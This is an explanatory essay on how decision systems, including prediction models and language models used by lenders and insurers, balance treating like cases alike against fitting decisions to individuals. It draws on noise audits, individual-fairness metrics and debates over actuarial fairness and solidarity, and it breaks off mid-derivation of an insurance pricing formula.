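# Consistency versus individualization in AI systems that decide about people

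## What do consistency and individualization ask of a decider?

Banks, insurers, courts and welfare offices make decisions about large numbers of people, and many now use AI systems to help. A decider is a person, office or AI system whose output determines or strongly influences what happens to someone. People have long demanded both consistency and individualization from deciders. Consistency means treating cases the same way when they are alike in the ways that matter. Individualization means fitting the treatment to the particular person. Most people want both, but sometimes the two conflict.

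Suppose Ruth and Owen apply to the same lender for the same loan. The lender has identical records on them, showing the same income and debts, five years at one address, and two missed payments in the past twelve months. Owen missed his payments because he spent the money on other things, while Ruth missed hers because she was in hospital. She has since recovered and gone back to work, but the lender's form has no place to explain missed payments.

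Consistency requires the lender to give both applicants the same answer if it looks only at the recorded data. If the lender accepts Ruth and refuses Owen only because different clerks opened their files, Owen has a fair complaint. Individualization requires the lender to find out about the hospital stay, or at least to listen when Ruth brings it up, and then to consider what two missed payments show about her.

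*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) connects both demands with Aristotle, who held that like cases deserve like treatment, but also that on some matters, including human behaviour, "it is not possible to pronounce rightly in general terms". German lawyers call the second idea *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case. The two demands lead to different kinds of complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* borrows a distinction from the philosopher Joel Feinberg between cases where what a person is due depends on how others fare and cases where it does not. Owen complains that Ruth got a loan when he did not, whereas Ruth could object that the lender had misread her even if she had been the only applicant that year.

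Lending to Ruth and refusing Owen would be inconsistent only if her illness is irrelevant to the decision. If it is relevant, the two only looked alike on the form. Philosophers disagree, though, about how to tell which similarities and differences are relevant.

American lending law provides for both consistency and individualization. Under the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender may limit the kinds of credit history it considers, provided it applies the limits to all applicants without regard to sex, marital status or any other forbidden ground. But a lender that relies on Ruth's credit history must also consider, if she asks, information suggesting that the history gives a wrong picture of her. It would have to consider her hospital letter but could still refuse her.

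### Finer classes and single cases

The lender could individualize in two different ways. One is finer classification, which means sorting people into smaller classes by using more recorded features. Say 30 in 100 past borrowers with two missed payments defaulted. The lender adds a field for the reason and finds that, among borrowers who missed payments during a hospital stay and then returned to work, only 10 in 100 defaulted. Ruth now belongs to a smaller class with a lower default rate, so she gets her loan without anyone having looked into her life in particular.

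The other way is case-by-case assessment. A loan officer reads the hospital letter, perhaps phones Ruth's employer, and forms a view from all her relevant circumstances, including ones the form's designers didn't foresee.

Sorting people finely and listening to each of them are separate practices, and a system can do one without the other. Some car insurers install a "black box" that records how a customer drives. Such an insurer could charge every customer a different price while giving none of them a way to explain that they braked hard to avoid a child. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) point out in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* that the insurer can make sense of the data from one driver's box only by comparing it with data from other drivers. A school's hardship committee, by contrast, might spend an hour listening to each family but use only one category, "hardship".

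Consistency and individualization are easy to confuse because both respond to the complaint "you have lumped me in with people who are not like me". Binns uses the difference to challenge "individual fairness", a formal requirement in machine learning that people who are similar for a task receive similar outcomes. A model that meets this requirement still gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features. Binns argues that, under the stricter idea of justice in the particular case, such a model still generalizes about a group, as cruder models do, though the group is smaller.

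### Rules and standards

Lawyers draw a related distinction between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 65 mph, fixes the outcome from stated facts, while a standard, such as an instruction to drive reasonably, leaves the outcome to judgment. The lender's rule might be "refuse anyone with two or more missed payments in twelve months", and its standard might be "lend to people who are likely to repay".

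*Rules Versus Standards*, by the legal scholar Kaplow (1992), distinguishes the two by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while an official gives a standard its content afterwards, when applying it to the facts. Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate question, so a rule can be one line long or contain hundreds of categories and exceptions. The two kinds of individualization also differ in timing, since finer classification adds detail before the applicant arrives and case-by-case assessment adds it once the applicant is there.

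Rules get some cases wrong. The rule about missed payments excludes Ruth, who would probably repay, and accepts a gambler who has not missed a payment yet only because he has been lucky. A standard can avoid both mistakes, but applicants cannot be sure in advance whether they will qualify, and two officers may interpret it differently.

Companies that build language models face the same choice between rules and judgment. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) weigh the two approaches in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how it wants its model Claude to behave. Clear rules are transparent and predictable, make violations easy to spot, and make the model harder to manipulate, but they fail in situations that nobody anticipated. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment. They think rules make most sense where errors would be very harmful, where judgment may not be robust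 enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. That last condition applies to lending too. If applicants learn that a lender makes allowances for illness, some will have a reason to forge hospital letters.

### Noise and bias

Judgment also brings noise, which is unwanted variation in decisions about the same or equivalent cases. *Noise*, by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, describes a customer who accidentally sent the same application file to two offices of a financial firm. Staff in both offices were supposed to follow the same guidelines but returned very different quotes, and the customer took the business to a competitor.

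Bias is a different kind of error. It is the average error, the amount by which judgments miss in the same direction. Suppose the right premium for a customer is $1,000, and four underwriters in each of three offices quote for that customer.

| Office | Four quotes | Bias (average error) | Noise (standard deviation of the quotes) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,100, $1,100, $1,100, $1,100 | $100 | $0 | 10,000 |
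| B | $900, $1,100, $900, $1,100 | $0 | $100 | 10,000 |
| C | $1,000, $1,200, $1,000, $1,200 | $100 | $100 | 20,000 |

The last column is the average of the four quotes' squared distances from $1,000. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, an interview by Nesterak, the psychologist gives the equation that relates the columns: mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. Office A is perfectly consistent and overcharges everyone. Office B is right on average, but a customer may pay $1,100 when another underwriter there would have charged $900. If Office B replaced its underwriters with a formula that always returned $1,100, the noise would disappear but the total error would not change.

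An algorithm can be consistent and still be biased. Kahneman's co-author Olivier Sibony told Sperling-Magro and Fusaro, in *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, that algorithms eliminate noise as long as the algorithm stays the same, but he conceded that one trained on biased human judgments may introduce bias. Sunstein (2022) similarly argues in *Governing by Algorithm?* that algorithms can counteract the mental shortcuts that mislead people, but can also perpetuate discrimination already present in their inputs.

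Noise is easier to measure than bias, because measuring it doesn't require knowing the right answer. In a "noise audit", an organization gives the same file to many employees separately and compares their decisions. Kahneman and his co-authors describe an insurer whose executives expected differences of about 10 percent but found differences of about 55 percent.

An audit of past decisions is harder to interpret. Suppose a thoughtful officer lends to Ruth because of her recovery, which the form doesn't record, and refuses Owen, whose form is identical. An auditor who sees only the forms can't tell whether the different outcomes reflect individualization or noise.

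### How the two kinds of AI decider work

The older kind of AI decider is a prediction model. The lender collects records of past loans, including features such as the borrower's income, debts and missed payments, and whether the borrower repaid. A program then searches for the feature weights that best predict repayment in those records. The model applies these weights to a new applicant's features to produce a score, say a 30% chance of default. If the lender sets a threshold of 25% and refuses everyone above it, it refuses both Ruth and Owen. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2014) similarly defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically, based on key attributes of the applicant".

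Such a model is best at repeating itself, producing the same score from the same features every time, at least until the lender retrains it. It can also weigh far more features than a clerk could keep in mind. In Kaplow's terms, the model and its threshold together are a rule, although an extremely detailed one that nobody wrote by hand.

An automated system can't consider a fact that it has no field for. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a system that assessed whether ill people qualified for a caregiver at the state's expense. One field asked about foot problems, and an assessor entered that one person had none because the person was an amputee. A human reviewer who learned the reason would have seen at once what it meant for the person's need for care, but the software had no field for it. Adding fields helps only up to a point. A model can learn how much weight to give a field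 only if enough past cases include it, and collecting the information may be expensive or intrusive.

Language models take in a case differently. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word, then trained further to follow instructions. To use one as a decider, the lender gives it instructions along with the file, which contains the form, the bank statements and Ruth's letter. The model generates a recommendation piece by piece, usually with reasons. The instructions can be a rule, a standard or a mixture of the two, such as "refuse applicants with two missed payments unless there is a good explanation".

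Because the language model reads ordinary prose, the hospital letter can affect the result even if no one made a box for it. This removes much, but not all, of the prediction model's difficulty. If Ruth never mentions her illness, it is not in the file, and the language model cannot consider it unless the lender has set it up to ask questions.

Language models are less reliable, however, at repeating a decision. They usually pick each next word partly at random from the likely ones, so two runs on the same file can end in different recommendations. Even with the randomness switched off, rewording the input without changing the facts may change the answer, and researchers have begun to measure how often this happens.

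It is debatable whether reading the whole file amounts to case-by-case assessment. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, holds that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice. That seems right for a scorecard with fixed fields, but it is less obvious for a system that can read a letter nobody anticipated and explain what difference it makes. Applying the claim to such systems probably requires a further reason, for instance that a machine cannot appreciate the moral side of what it is doing.

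### The reasons behind each demand

People who defend consistency often start with predictability. Barocas and colleagues argue that inconsistent decisions keep people from planning their lives, since nobody can work towards a loan or a college place if the conditions depend on who reviews the application. They also argue that a person is entitled to the same decision as someone similar unless there is a reason for the difference. Fixed criteria also protect against favoritism, because an officer who must apply the same test to everyone has less room to help a friend.

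Consistency does not make a decision good. Barocas and colleagues imagine a coach who consistently but arbitrarily picks a track team by the color of the runners' sneakers.

Some people go further than consistency and want uniform treatment even where cases differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of airport security, where everyone's bag is scanned even though some passengers are more likely than others to be carrying something forbidden. Many people regard this as the fair way to do it.

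The case for individualization rests on several reasons, which can support different decisions. The most familiar is accuracy. Ruth's missed payments are a poor guide to what she will do next, so a lender who knows about her illness will predict better. Another is desert, since Ruth was not careless and a refusal would penalize her for having been ill. These two reasons conflict if the illness is likely to return next winter, because an accurate lender then has grounds to refuse her, though she deserves the refusal no more than before. A third reason is need. If Ruth wants the loan to replace a broken boiler, that is a reason to help her whether or not it affects her chance of repaying. A fourth is mercy, which can extend even to Owen, who has no excuse and can only ask the lender to overlook what he did.

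Finer classification mainly serves accuracy. The lender could add a field for broken boilers, but a model trained to predict repayment will use that field only to predict repayment. If people with broken boilers default more often, Ruth's need will count against her. If the lender wants need or mercy to matter in its own right, it has to build that into the target or the threshold, or let someone depart from the score.

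Leaving room for individual review raises another question of consistency, which is who gets that review. US lenders may combine a credit score with a separate review based on judgment, and many organizations have a person available to consider facts the software does not cover. Binns warns that such review can be uneven. If only applicants who know to ask for it receive it, an officer reads Ruth's letter, while another patient with the same history who didn't think to write one is judged on the score alone.

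## When are two cases alike?

Someone has to choose which facts about Ruth and Owen count before anyone can demand that they be treated the same. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued about whether the demand adds anything once that choice is made, and computer scientists met the same difficulty when they tried to write the demand as a formula.

People usually credit Aristotle with the maxim that like cases should be treated alike. Schwarzschild, in *Constitutional Law and Equality*, describes Aristotle's ideal as proportional equality and equates it with treating likes alike. Thomsen (2018), in *Concept, Principle, and Norm*, is sceptical of the attribution and interprets the usual source passage as advice to distribute goods according to desert. On either reading, a decider needs some measure of desert before comparing two people.

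In a passage that Thomsen quotes, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart divides the idea of justice into a constant part, the precept to treat like cases alike, and "a shifting or varying criterion" for deciding when cases are alike for a given purpose. A lender's criterion might be the chance of repayment. A hardship fund's would be need, so its decision would take account of Ruth's broken boiler and might ignore the missed payments.

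### Westen's argument that equality is empty

Westen, in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), argued that the maxim that like cases should be treated alike has lasted so long because it has no content. Burton's reply from the same year, *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, sets out the steps of the argument. "Alike" must mean alike in the respects that matter morally. If it meant alike in every respect, the maxim would apply to nobody, because no two people are identical. If it meant alike in some respect, everyone would have to get the same treatment, because any two people have something in common. But deciding which respects matter morally already means adopting a rule about who should get what.

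Westen thought that once the rule is in place, equality adds nothing to it. Suppose the lender's rule is to refuse anyone with two missed payments. An officer can apply it to Owen without looking at Ruth's file, and to Ruth without looking at Owen's. If the officer gets both right, the two applicants receive the same answer without anyone needing the maxim. Westen added that talk of equality causes confusion and logical errors, and recommended giving it up. The jurist Hans Kelsen had taken a similar view of "equality before the law". He wrote, in the passage Thomsen quotes, that it requires only that officials apply the law as it is meant, whether the law is just or not.

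### How well do the replies work?

Burton replies that the same analysis would make rules empty too, so if emptiness is a reason to banish equality, it is also a reason to banish rules. Imagine that an American state makes it a crime to hang the governor in effigy. The Constitution protects "the freedom of speech", but those words alone do not show whether hanging an effigy is speech. A court has to decide whether it is more like making a public speech against the governor or more like hanging an actual person. Someone must also choose which rule governs the case and how to describe the facts before any deduction can start. Rules and judgments of likeness therefore depend equally on each other.

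This is a good answer to the view that a rule is complete before anyone applies it to facts. It is weaker where a clerk can simply count, though even "missed payment" has unclear cases. If Owen's money arrived a day late because his bank had an outage, someone has to decide whether that is enough like forgetting to pay. With an automated system, whoever filled in the credit record may have decided this long before the model received it.

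Another reply is that equality explains why anyone should apply rules evenly. Suppose a manager waives the missed-payment rule for her golf partners and applies it to Owen. On Westen's account, the manager's mistake was breaking the rule. But Owen would have gained nothing if she had kept to it, since he would still have no loan. He objects that the lender takes some applicants more seriously than others, which is a complaint about his standing among them. Westen's account leaves this complaint out. However, the reply relies on the substantive belief that the applicants matter equally, and Westen could accept this belief and still say that the maxim is empty. The reply also doesn't help the lender decide whether to count a stay in hospital.

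Thomsen argues that the maxim is not redundant, because officials can follow a rule and still treat like cases differently. Suppose the lender's staff have misread the rule and approved 90 of the last 100 applicants with two missed payments. An officer then reads it correctly and refuses Owen. She has followed the rule but treated him worse than nearly everyone like him. The maxim and the rule support different decisions here, so they can't be the same requirement.

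The maxim "treat like cases alike" may still be bad advice. Thomsen imagines a court that treats everyone unjustly but perfectly consistently, until by accident it treats one case as justice requires. Nobody notices, and the difference makes nobody better or worse off. Thomsen sees no reason, not even a weak one, for the court to have treated that case as badly as the rest. This is a version of the "levelling-down" objection, which philosophers raise against any view on which equality is in some way good even when it is better for no one.

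Intuitions about such a strange case may differ, and Thomsen reports that one reviewer had the opposite intuition. He also discusses a more ordinary example from the legal philosopher Alfonso Ruiz Miguel. An office is supposed to issue certificates after a day but normally issues them within five minutes. When one man argues with the official, the official tells him to come back tomorrow. The man seems to have a grievance even though the official has followed the rule. Thomsen suspects that we are reacting to the official's malice and the man's humiliation rather than to the inequality itself. He may be right, but a real lender can't separate these things so neatly, because its applicants talk to each other and resent what they find out.

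Thomsen ultimately defends like treatment as a working norm, for practical reasons. Officials who follow earlier decisions save time by not repeating the reasoning, and those decisions are some evidence of the right answer. If three officers judge a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, their majority has a 64.8% chance. But this gain depends on their independence. A thousand past decisions by one model are not independent judgments, so a lender that treats them as precedent may repeat a single mistake.

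A more modest reply to Westen treats the maxim as a presumption. People start out with a claim to the same treatment, and whoever departs from it must justify doing so. If the lender approves Ruth and refuses Owen, the fact that her illness explains the missed payments might justify the difference, but the fact that a different clerk opened the file could not. Courts have developed similar doctrines. I think the presumption is the most useful thing left of the maxim, because it settles who has to give a justification.

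The presumption does not determine which explanations are good enough. A lender that answers "Owen rents his home" has pointed to a real difference, but Owen will want to know why renting should count, and both of them need Hart's criterion again to settle that.

### Likeness as a distance

In 2012 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and four colleagues turned the maxim into a mathematical condition, the "individual fairness" that Binns contrasts with justice in the particular case. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, states it this way. For every pair of people x and y,

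D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M is the decider, which gives each person a probability of each possible outcome. D is the distance between two people's probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, it can be the difference between their chances of a yes. The distance d measures how different the two people are with respect to the task. D may not exceed d, which means that the difference in how two people are treated may not be greater than the difference between them.

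Fleisher gives the example of two college applicants from the same school with similar grades and test scores. One comes from a less wealthy family, but the similarity measure ignores wealth and puts the two only 0.01 apart. A model trained on past admissions scores the richer applicant 0.9 and the other 0.7. The 0.2 gap is twenty times what the condition allows.

The condition concerns applicants' chances rather than their results. If two identical applicants each have a 50% chance of a loan, a lottery can accept one and refuse the other without breaking the condition. A sharp cutoff usually breaks it, because people on either side of the cutoff can be almost the same. The lender with a 25% threshold approves someone whose predicted risk is 24.9% and refuses someone at 25.1%, so the first has a 100% chance of approval and the second has none. Fleisher cites a related complaint by Johnson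 and Jordan, that a distance version of the maxim would forbid a minimum age for driving. The lender could comply by letting the chance of approval fall gradually as risk rises, but some applicants would then be refused by lottery.

Much depends on d, the measure of distance between two people. A third applicant, Nadia, has missed no payments but otherwise has the same record as Ruth and Owen. One measure adds 0.3 to the distance between two people for each extra payment one of them has missed. Another does the same but ignores payments missed during a hospital stay. The lender is choosing between two models. Model 1 gives Ruth and Owen a 30% chance of approval and Nadia a 90% chance. Model 2 gives Ruth and Nadia a 90% chance and Owen a 30% chance.

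| Pair | Distance, counting every missed payment | Distance, ignoring hospital stays | Gap in chances, model 1 | Gap in chances, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Owen | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Ruth and Nadia | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Owen and Nadia | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If every missed payment counts, model 1 passes and model 2 fails, because model 2 treats Ruth and Owen differently. If payments missed during hospital stays don't count, model 2 passes and model 1 fails, because model 1 treats Ruth and Nadia differently. Only the measure has changed, and the inequality gives the lender no basis for choosing between the two measures.

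### Can this be what fairness means?

Fleisher argues that individual fairness can't be the correct definition of fairness, though some of its supporters presented it that way. A college that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, and so does a risk-scoring system that raises everyone's score by the same arbitrary amount. Both satisfy the definition, yet the people they judge have good reason to complain. A defender could say that the college is unjust or foolish rather than unfair. Fleisher responds that a rejected applicant who called it unfair would be using the word properly, and that a sense of fairness too narrow to cover this case would be less relevant to making machine learning ethical. The counterexamples seem to refute the definition, but treating similar people similarly might still be one of several things fairness requires.

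Fleisher also makes a new version of Westen's point. One university's model learns from past decisions to prefer white applicants, and predicts success accurately because racism on campus and in the job market holds black students back. Another university adds points to black applicants' test scores to account for possible bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. In each case, someone could construct a similarity measure that the model satisfies. Fleisher thinks the two universities are morally very different, but telling them apart requires a judgment about which uses of race are fair. That judgment has to be made before choosing the measure, so using the measure to define fairness is circular.

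One response is that the measure is still a useful way to combine moral judgments people have already made. Fleisher finds this promising, and the formula does have a use that the bare maxim lacks. Ten thousand applicants make almost 50 million pairs, far too many for a committee to compare, but a program can check them all against an agreed measure. However, anyone who defends the formula this way has to give up the claim that it defines fairness.

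### Who supplies the measure?

Dwork and her colleagues suggested using the best approximation that society could agree on. Few organizations have such a measure, so researchers have tried to learn one. Some have worked mainly from data. As Binns describes their 2013 method, Zemel and colleagues map people to clusters around "prototypes" and use the clusters as a stand-in for similarity. Others have relied on human judgment. According to Fleisher, Ilvento (2020) builds a measure from human arbiters' judgments about whether individuals are relevantly similar, while Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) use human feedback and hand-picked groups of similar examples. The hope is that people can recognize similarity even if they have no theory of it, and that their errors will cancel out over enough arbiters.

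Fleisher objects that averaging removes noise but leaves any bias that the arbiters share, for instance against women. He recommends also checking the results with group statistics, which can reveal a bias that is hard to see in any one pair. The choice of arbiters matters too. Loan officers who have spent years chasing late payments may put Ruth closer to Owen than people who have been seriously ill would, and adding more loan officers won't correct that.

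Borrowing a measure from another task is risky too. Dwork and colleagues mentioned a system for diagnosing heart patients as a possible source, but Fleisher doubts that such a system would include the moral judgments a fairness measure needs. Two patients may be medically similar and still differ in ways that matter for deciding who should get treatment first.

### Values that share no scale

Perhaps some tasks have no correct measure, however good the arbiters are. Fleisher argues for this with the example of two college applicants, Bridget and Claire, who have the same grades and the same test score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity, and Claire has won science competitions. The admissions committee cares about both community and intellectual achievement, and can't decide between them. Then Claire retakes the test and scores 1320. The committee still can't decide, which seems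 reasonable, although Claire's application is now clearly better than it was.

If Alice is the ideal student, a numerical measure of similarity should give each applicant's distance from her. Fleisher takes the committee's indecision to mean that Bridget and Claire are equally far from Alice. Claire's extra 20 points did not break the tie, so she and Bridget are still equally far from Alice. Claire's distance is therefore the same as before the retake, but it must also be smaller, because her application improved. No set of numbers can satisfy all these conditions. Fleisher concludes that the committee's values are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common unit for trading one against another, and that no accurate numerical measure of similarity can combine them.

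The step from indecision to equal distance is questionable. Individual fairness requires only a limit on how far apart Bridget's and Claire's chances may be, and the committee could set that limit at 0.1 without ranking them. But if its values have no common unit, the committee will struggle to explain why the limit should be 0.1 and not 0.3, and a rejected applicant may reasonably ask. Fleisher considers replacing distances with a rough ranking by similarity, which would avoid the contradiction but constrain the decider less. The problem is milder for a lender that cares only about repayment, because predicted default gives it a single scale. It returns if the lender also wants to weigh need or mercy.

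Fleisher would keep individual fairness as one tool among several. A clear violation of it is evidence of unfairness, while satisfying it is evidence of fairness that other findings, including findings about groups, can override.

### Do individuals and groups compete?

Group fairness requires some statistic to match across groups such as men and women. Under statistical parity, the lender approves the same share of each group. Under equal calibration, risk scores are equally reliable for each group, so about 20% of the people with a score of 20% default in both. Many researchers have assumed that group and individual fairness conflict. For example, if the lender raises women's approval rate to match men's, it may refuse a man but approve a woman with a slightly worse record.

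Binns thinks this misplaces the disagreement. Suppose the bank's clerks have been more lenient with men about repayment deadlines. A woman with two recorded late payments may then have paid as promptly as a man with one. A bank that believes this could, for the same reason, either adjust its similarity measure to put the two close together or require equal approval rates for men and women. A bank that believes the records reflect people's own choices can use the unadjusted records as its measure, or require equal calibration. The conflict is between an unadjusted measure and equal approval rates, which rest on opposite beliefs about why the records differ. The refused man's complaint then depends largely on whether the woman's record means the same as his.

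Binns is convincing about the source of the conflict, but measures that share an assumption can still permit different decisions. Fleisher describes a college that vets majority applicants carefully and then admits the right proportion of minority applicants at random. The college achieves statistical parity, but a hard-working minority applicant who loses the draw still has a strong complaint. Individual fairness can detect this problem when statistical parity does not.

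Adjusting for a group also doesn't account for differences within it. In one of Binns's examples, a college decides that adversity lowers the test scores of a disadvantaged group's members by 100 points on average, so it treats a member who scored 1500 as similar to a non-member who scored 1600. A member who had private tutors gets the same 100 points as one who worked nights. The allowance for Ruth was more personal because it was based on her own hospital stay. A college could try to do the same by recording each applicant's particular obstacles, but it would need much more information, and fewer applicants would count as alike with each feature it added.

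## Should an insurance premium follow each person's own risk?

Insurers were sorting customers into finer risk groups long before computers. Each time they take another feature into account, people who used to pay the same premium start to pay different ones. Insurers, economists and philosophers have therefore long argued about how far this should go.

Suppose an insurer covers 200 drivers and every crash costs it $20,000. Half the drivers have a 2% chance of crashing in the coming year and the other half have an 8% chance. Expected claims, the chance of a crash times its cost, are $400 for a low-risk driver and $1,600 for a high-risk one. Leaving aside office costs and profit, the insurer needs $200,000, which it could collect by charging everyone $1,000.

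### The premium as expected claims

Actuarial fairness is the view that a premium should equal the customer's expected claims, given what is known of their risk. In symbols,

premium = E[Y | X]

Y is the amount the customer will claim during the year, X is the set of features the insurer has on record, and E means the average over everyone with those features. If the insurer can tell the two groups apart, the actuarially fair premiums are $400 and $1,600. If it can't, X is the same for all 200 drivers and $1,000 is actuarially fair for each of them. A driver's "fair" premium can therefore change when the insurer learns something new, even if her driving stays the same.

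Writers on insurance usually trace the term to the economist Kenneth Arrow, in *Uncertainty and Medical Care* (1963). He imagined a company that charges a person the average of their uncertain medical costs and then pays the actual costs. Anyone who prefers a certain sum to a gamble with the same average would buy this policy, and Arrow added that they would still buy it at a higher price if it was "not too unfair". "Fair" here means roughly what it means in "a fair bet", where the two sides exchange equal expected sums, and Arrow doesn't compare one customer with another in this passage.

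Actuaries, who calculate insurers' risks and prices, call a price fair if customers with the same risk pay the same. Heras, Pradier and Teira trace this idea to an Aristotelian principle of justice in exchange, which took mathematical form in the 16th century and shaped life insurance over the next two hundred years. According to Barry and Charpentier's *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (2022), the Kansas insurance regulator ruled in 1909 that a rating was "not unfairly discriminatory" if it treated similar people the same way.

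On the view that premiums should follow individual risk, consistency and individualization do not conflict. Two drivers with the same risk pay the same, and charging a high-risk driver more than a low-risk one is consistent because they are not like cases. But this view treats risk as the only relevant difference between people, and those who favor solidarity, the sharing of costs between members of a pool, reject that.

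### Why charge people for their own risk?

At a pooled premium of $1,000, each low-risk driver pays $600 more than her expected claims and each high-risk driver pays $600 less. The low-risk driver can object that she was buying cover for herself and never agreed to support anyone else. Even an egalitarian might agree with her, because everyone pays the same price but some people get cover worth $1,600 and others get cover worth $400.

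Risk-based prices also reward care. If a high-risk driver slows down and cuts her expected claims by $300 a year, she saves $300 when her premium follows her risk, but only $1.50 when all 200 drivers share the cost equally. Economists use the term "moral hazard" for the effect of insurance on people's incentives to avoid a loss. Arrow's example is fire, which a homeowner mostly can't control but can make more likely by being careless. In *Why insurers pricing individual risk also erode risk pooling*, Green (2026) likewise argues that a home insurance premium close to the owner's actual risk gives the owner a stronger reason to replace a roof or cut back vegetation around the house.

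This argument applies only to risks that customers can reduce. A young driver can't change the age that raises her premium. Drivers also have a strong reason to avoid crashes whatever their premium is, since they might be hurt.

Charging everyone the same premium can also cause adverse selection, in which low-risk customers leave a pool and the people who remain cost more on average. Suppose low-risk drivers will pay at most $700. That is well above their expected claims of $400, because they value certainty, but it is less than the $1,000 premium, so they cancel. The insurer is left with 100 drivers who pay $1,000 and cost $1,600 each, so it has to raise the premium to $1,600. This benefits nobody. The high-risk drivers lose their subsidy, and the low-risk drivers lose cover that was worth $700 to them and would have cost $400 to provide.

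Competition can break up the pool even if every driver stays insured. If a rival can identify low-risk drivers and offers them cover for $450, they will switch, and the first insurer must copy the rival or keep only its most expensive customers. Barry and Charpentier say this is how segmentation, the industry's word for finer classification, quickly becomes "the rule of the game". The low-risk drivers stay insured but no longer subsidize the others. The trade publication Insurance Times counts this as a benefit of segmentation. It also lists lower average premiums, arguing that insurers who face less uncertainty can raise capital more cheaply.

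Adverse selection limits what a voluntary market can sustain, but it doesn't determine what is fair. It is much less of a problem if everyone has to join. Wilkie, in *Mutuality and solidarity*, describes comprehensiveness and compulsion as essential to solidarity in state social insurance. Even a voluntary pool can sustain some subsidy. If low-risk drivers pay $700 and high-risk drivers pay $1,300, the insurer breaks even and nobody has a reason to cancel.

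### Sharing luck, risk and income

Solidarity in insurance can mean several things. Chance solidarity means that people with the same risk share the cost of bad luck. If 100 low-risk drivers pay $400 each, about two will crash, and the premiums of the other 98 will help cover the cost. All insurance involves this, even when prices are fully based on risk. Risk solidarity means that low-risk people also pay part of the cost for high-risk people, as they do at the pooled price of $1,000. Income solidarity means that richer people pay part of the cost for poorer ones. The insurer could do this by charging the richer half of its drivers $1,400 and the poorer half $600, whatever their risk.

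Actuarial fairness requires chance solidarity and excludes the other two, which can conflict with each other. *That's not Fair! Navigating the Duality of Fairness in Insurance* (Chalkias, Jarzabkowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Swiss cantons where all homeowners pay a flat-rate premium for disaster cover, however exposed their homes are. The flat rate helps a poor family on a flood plain, but it also helps the rich owner of a lakeside house, partly at the expense of poorer people on higher ground.

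The main moral argument for risk solidarity is that people don't choose many of their risks. Nobody chooses their genes, for example, and a higher premium for a genetic disease adds a financial burden to the illness. It is less clear how far people choose where they live. Barry and Charpentier report that some writers treat living in a disaster-prone area as a choice that a premium may reflect, while others reply that poorer people often can't afford to live anywhere safer. Chalkias and colleagues cite a finding that half of Australia's uninsurable homes belong to people who are vulnerable in income, social background or education. Herzog (2025), in *Will big data lift the veil of ignorance?*, worries that an insurer with access to credit card data would classify someone as preferring pleasure to health when no shop near her sells healthier food.

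One compromise would charge people only for the risks they control. The Association of British Insurers (ABI) attributes this idea, "choice-sensitive fairness", to the philosophers John O'Neill and Martin O'Neill. Suppose $700 of the $1,200 gap between the two groups of drivers comes from speeding and $500 comes from dangerous roads near their homes. The high-risk drivers would pay the $700 themselves, and everyone would share the $500. Premiums would then be $650 and $1,350, and $650 is low enough to keep the low-risk group. Real insurers could rarely separate choice from circumstance this clearly. Someone may speed, for example, because her employer sets impossible delivery times.

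Another argument for solidarity is that some insurance provides access to necessities. Herzog thinks compulsory insurance matters most for basic goods that society would have a moral duty to provide anyway, and suggests basic healthcare as an example. If someone can't pay a risk-based health premium and then falls ill, other people must either pay for her treatment or let her go without. The argument is much weaker for optional goods. Herzog holds that society should treat a reckless motorcyclist's injuries but need not cover repairs to the motorcycle.

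Both arguments support helping high-risk people, but a flat premium isn't the only way to do it. The insurer could charge high-risk drivers $1,600, and the government could pay each of them a fixed $600 from taxes. A driver who cut her expected claims by $300 would still save the full $300, and low-risk drivers couldn't escape the cost by cancelling their policies. But somebody has to decide who qualifies, and a later government can cut the payment.

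Some countries have built a similar subsidy into the insurance market. Chalkias and colleagues spent four years studying a national home-insurance pool, which they call "Fair Inc" to protect the people they interviewed. Extreme weather had raised losses, and insurers had become better at identifying the homes most at risk, so more owners couldn't afford cover. Under the scheme, insurers may transfer high-risk homes to Fair Inc, which caps the premiums on those policies and covers its losses with a small levy on all policyholders. Insurers use their knowledge of risk to choose which homes to transfer, so the precise models that helped make cover unaffordable for these owners can also help direct a subsidy to them. Chalkias and colleagues conclude that risk modelling can serve different ideas of fairness.

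Such a subsidy can weaken an owner's reason to protect the house. Fair Inc tries to counter this by encouraging investment in disaster protection. The scheme is due to end after a fixed period, when the market is supposed to return to risk-based prices. That seems optimistic for houses that no affordable repair would make safe.

### A limit on the price ratio

Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *α-Fair Insurance Pricing*, propose a way to choose a point between the two ideals. They divide customers' features into ones that insurers may use freely and sensitive ones, such as sex, whose use regulators restrict. Among people with the same permitted features, the lowest premium must be at least a fraction α of the highest. The rule imposes no limit when α is 0, and these people all pay the same when α is 1.

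Suppose the low-risk and high-risk drivers differ only in a sensitive feature. With α at 0.5, the higher premium may be at most twice the lower one. To break even, the insurer needs the two premiums to add up to $2,000, so they come to about $667 and $1,333. The low-risk drivers stay, because $667 is below their limit of $700.

Zhang and colleagues' own method gives a different answer. It looks for premiums that are as close as possible to people's claims, as measured by squared error, while keeping to the ratio rule and collecting at least enough to cover each class's expected claims. For two groups of equal size, where the high-risk premium is H and the low-risk premium is αH, the method minimizes

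(αH − 400)² + (H − 1,600)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

H = (400α + 1,600) / (α² + 1)
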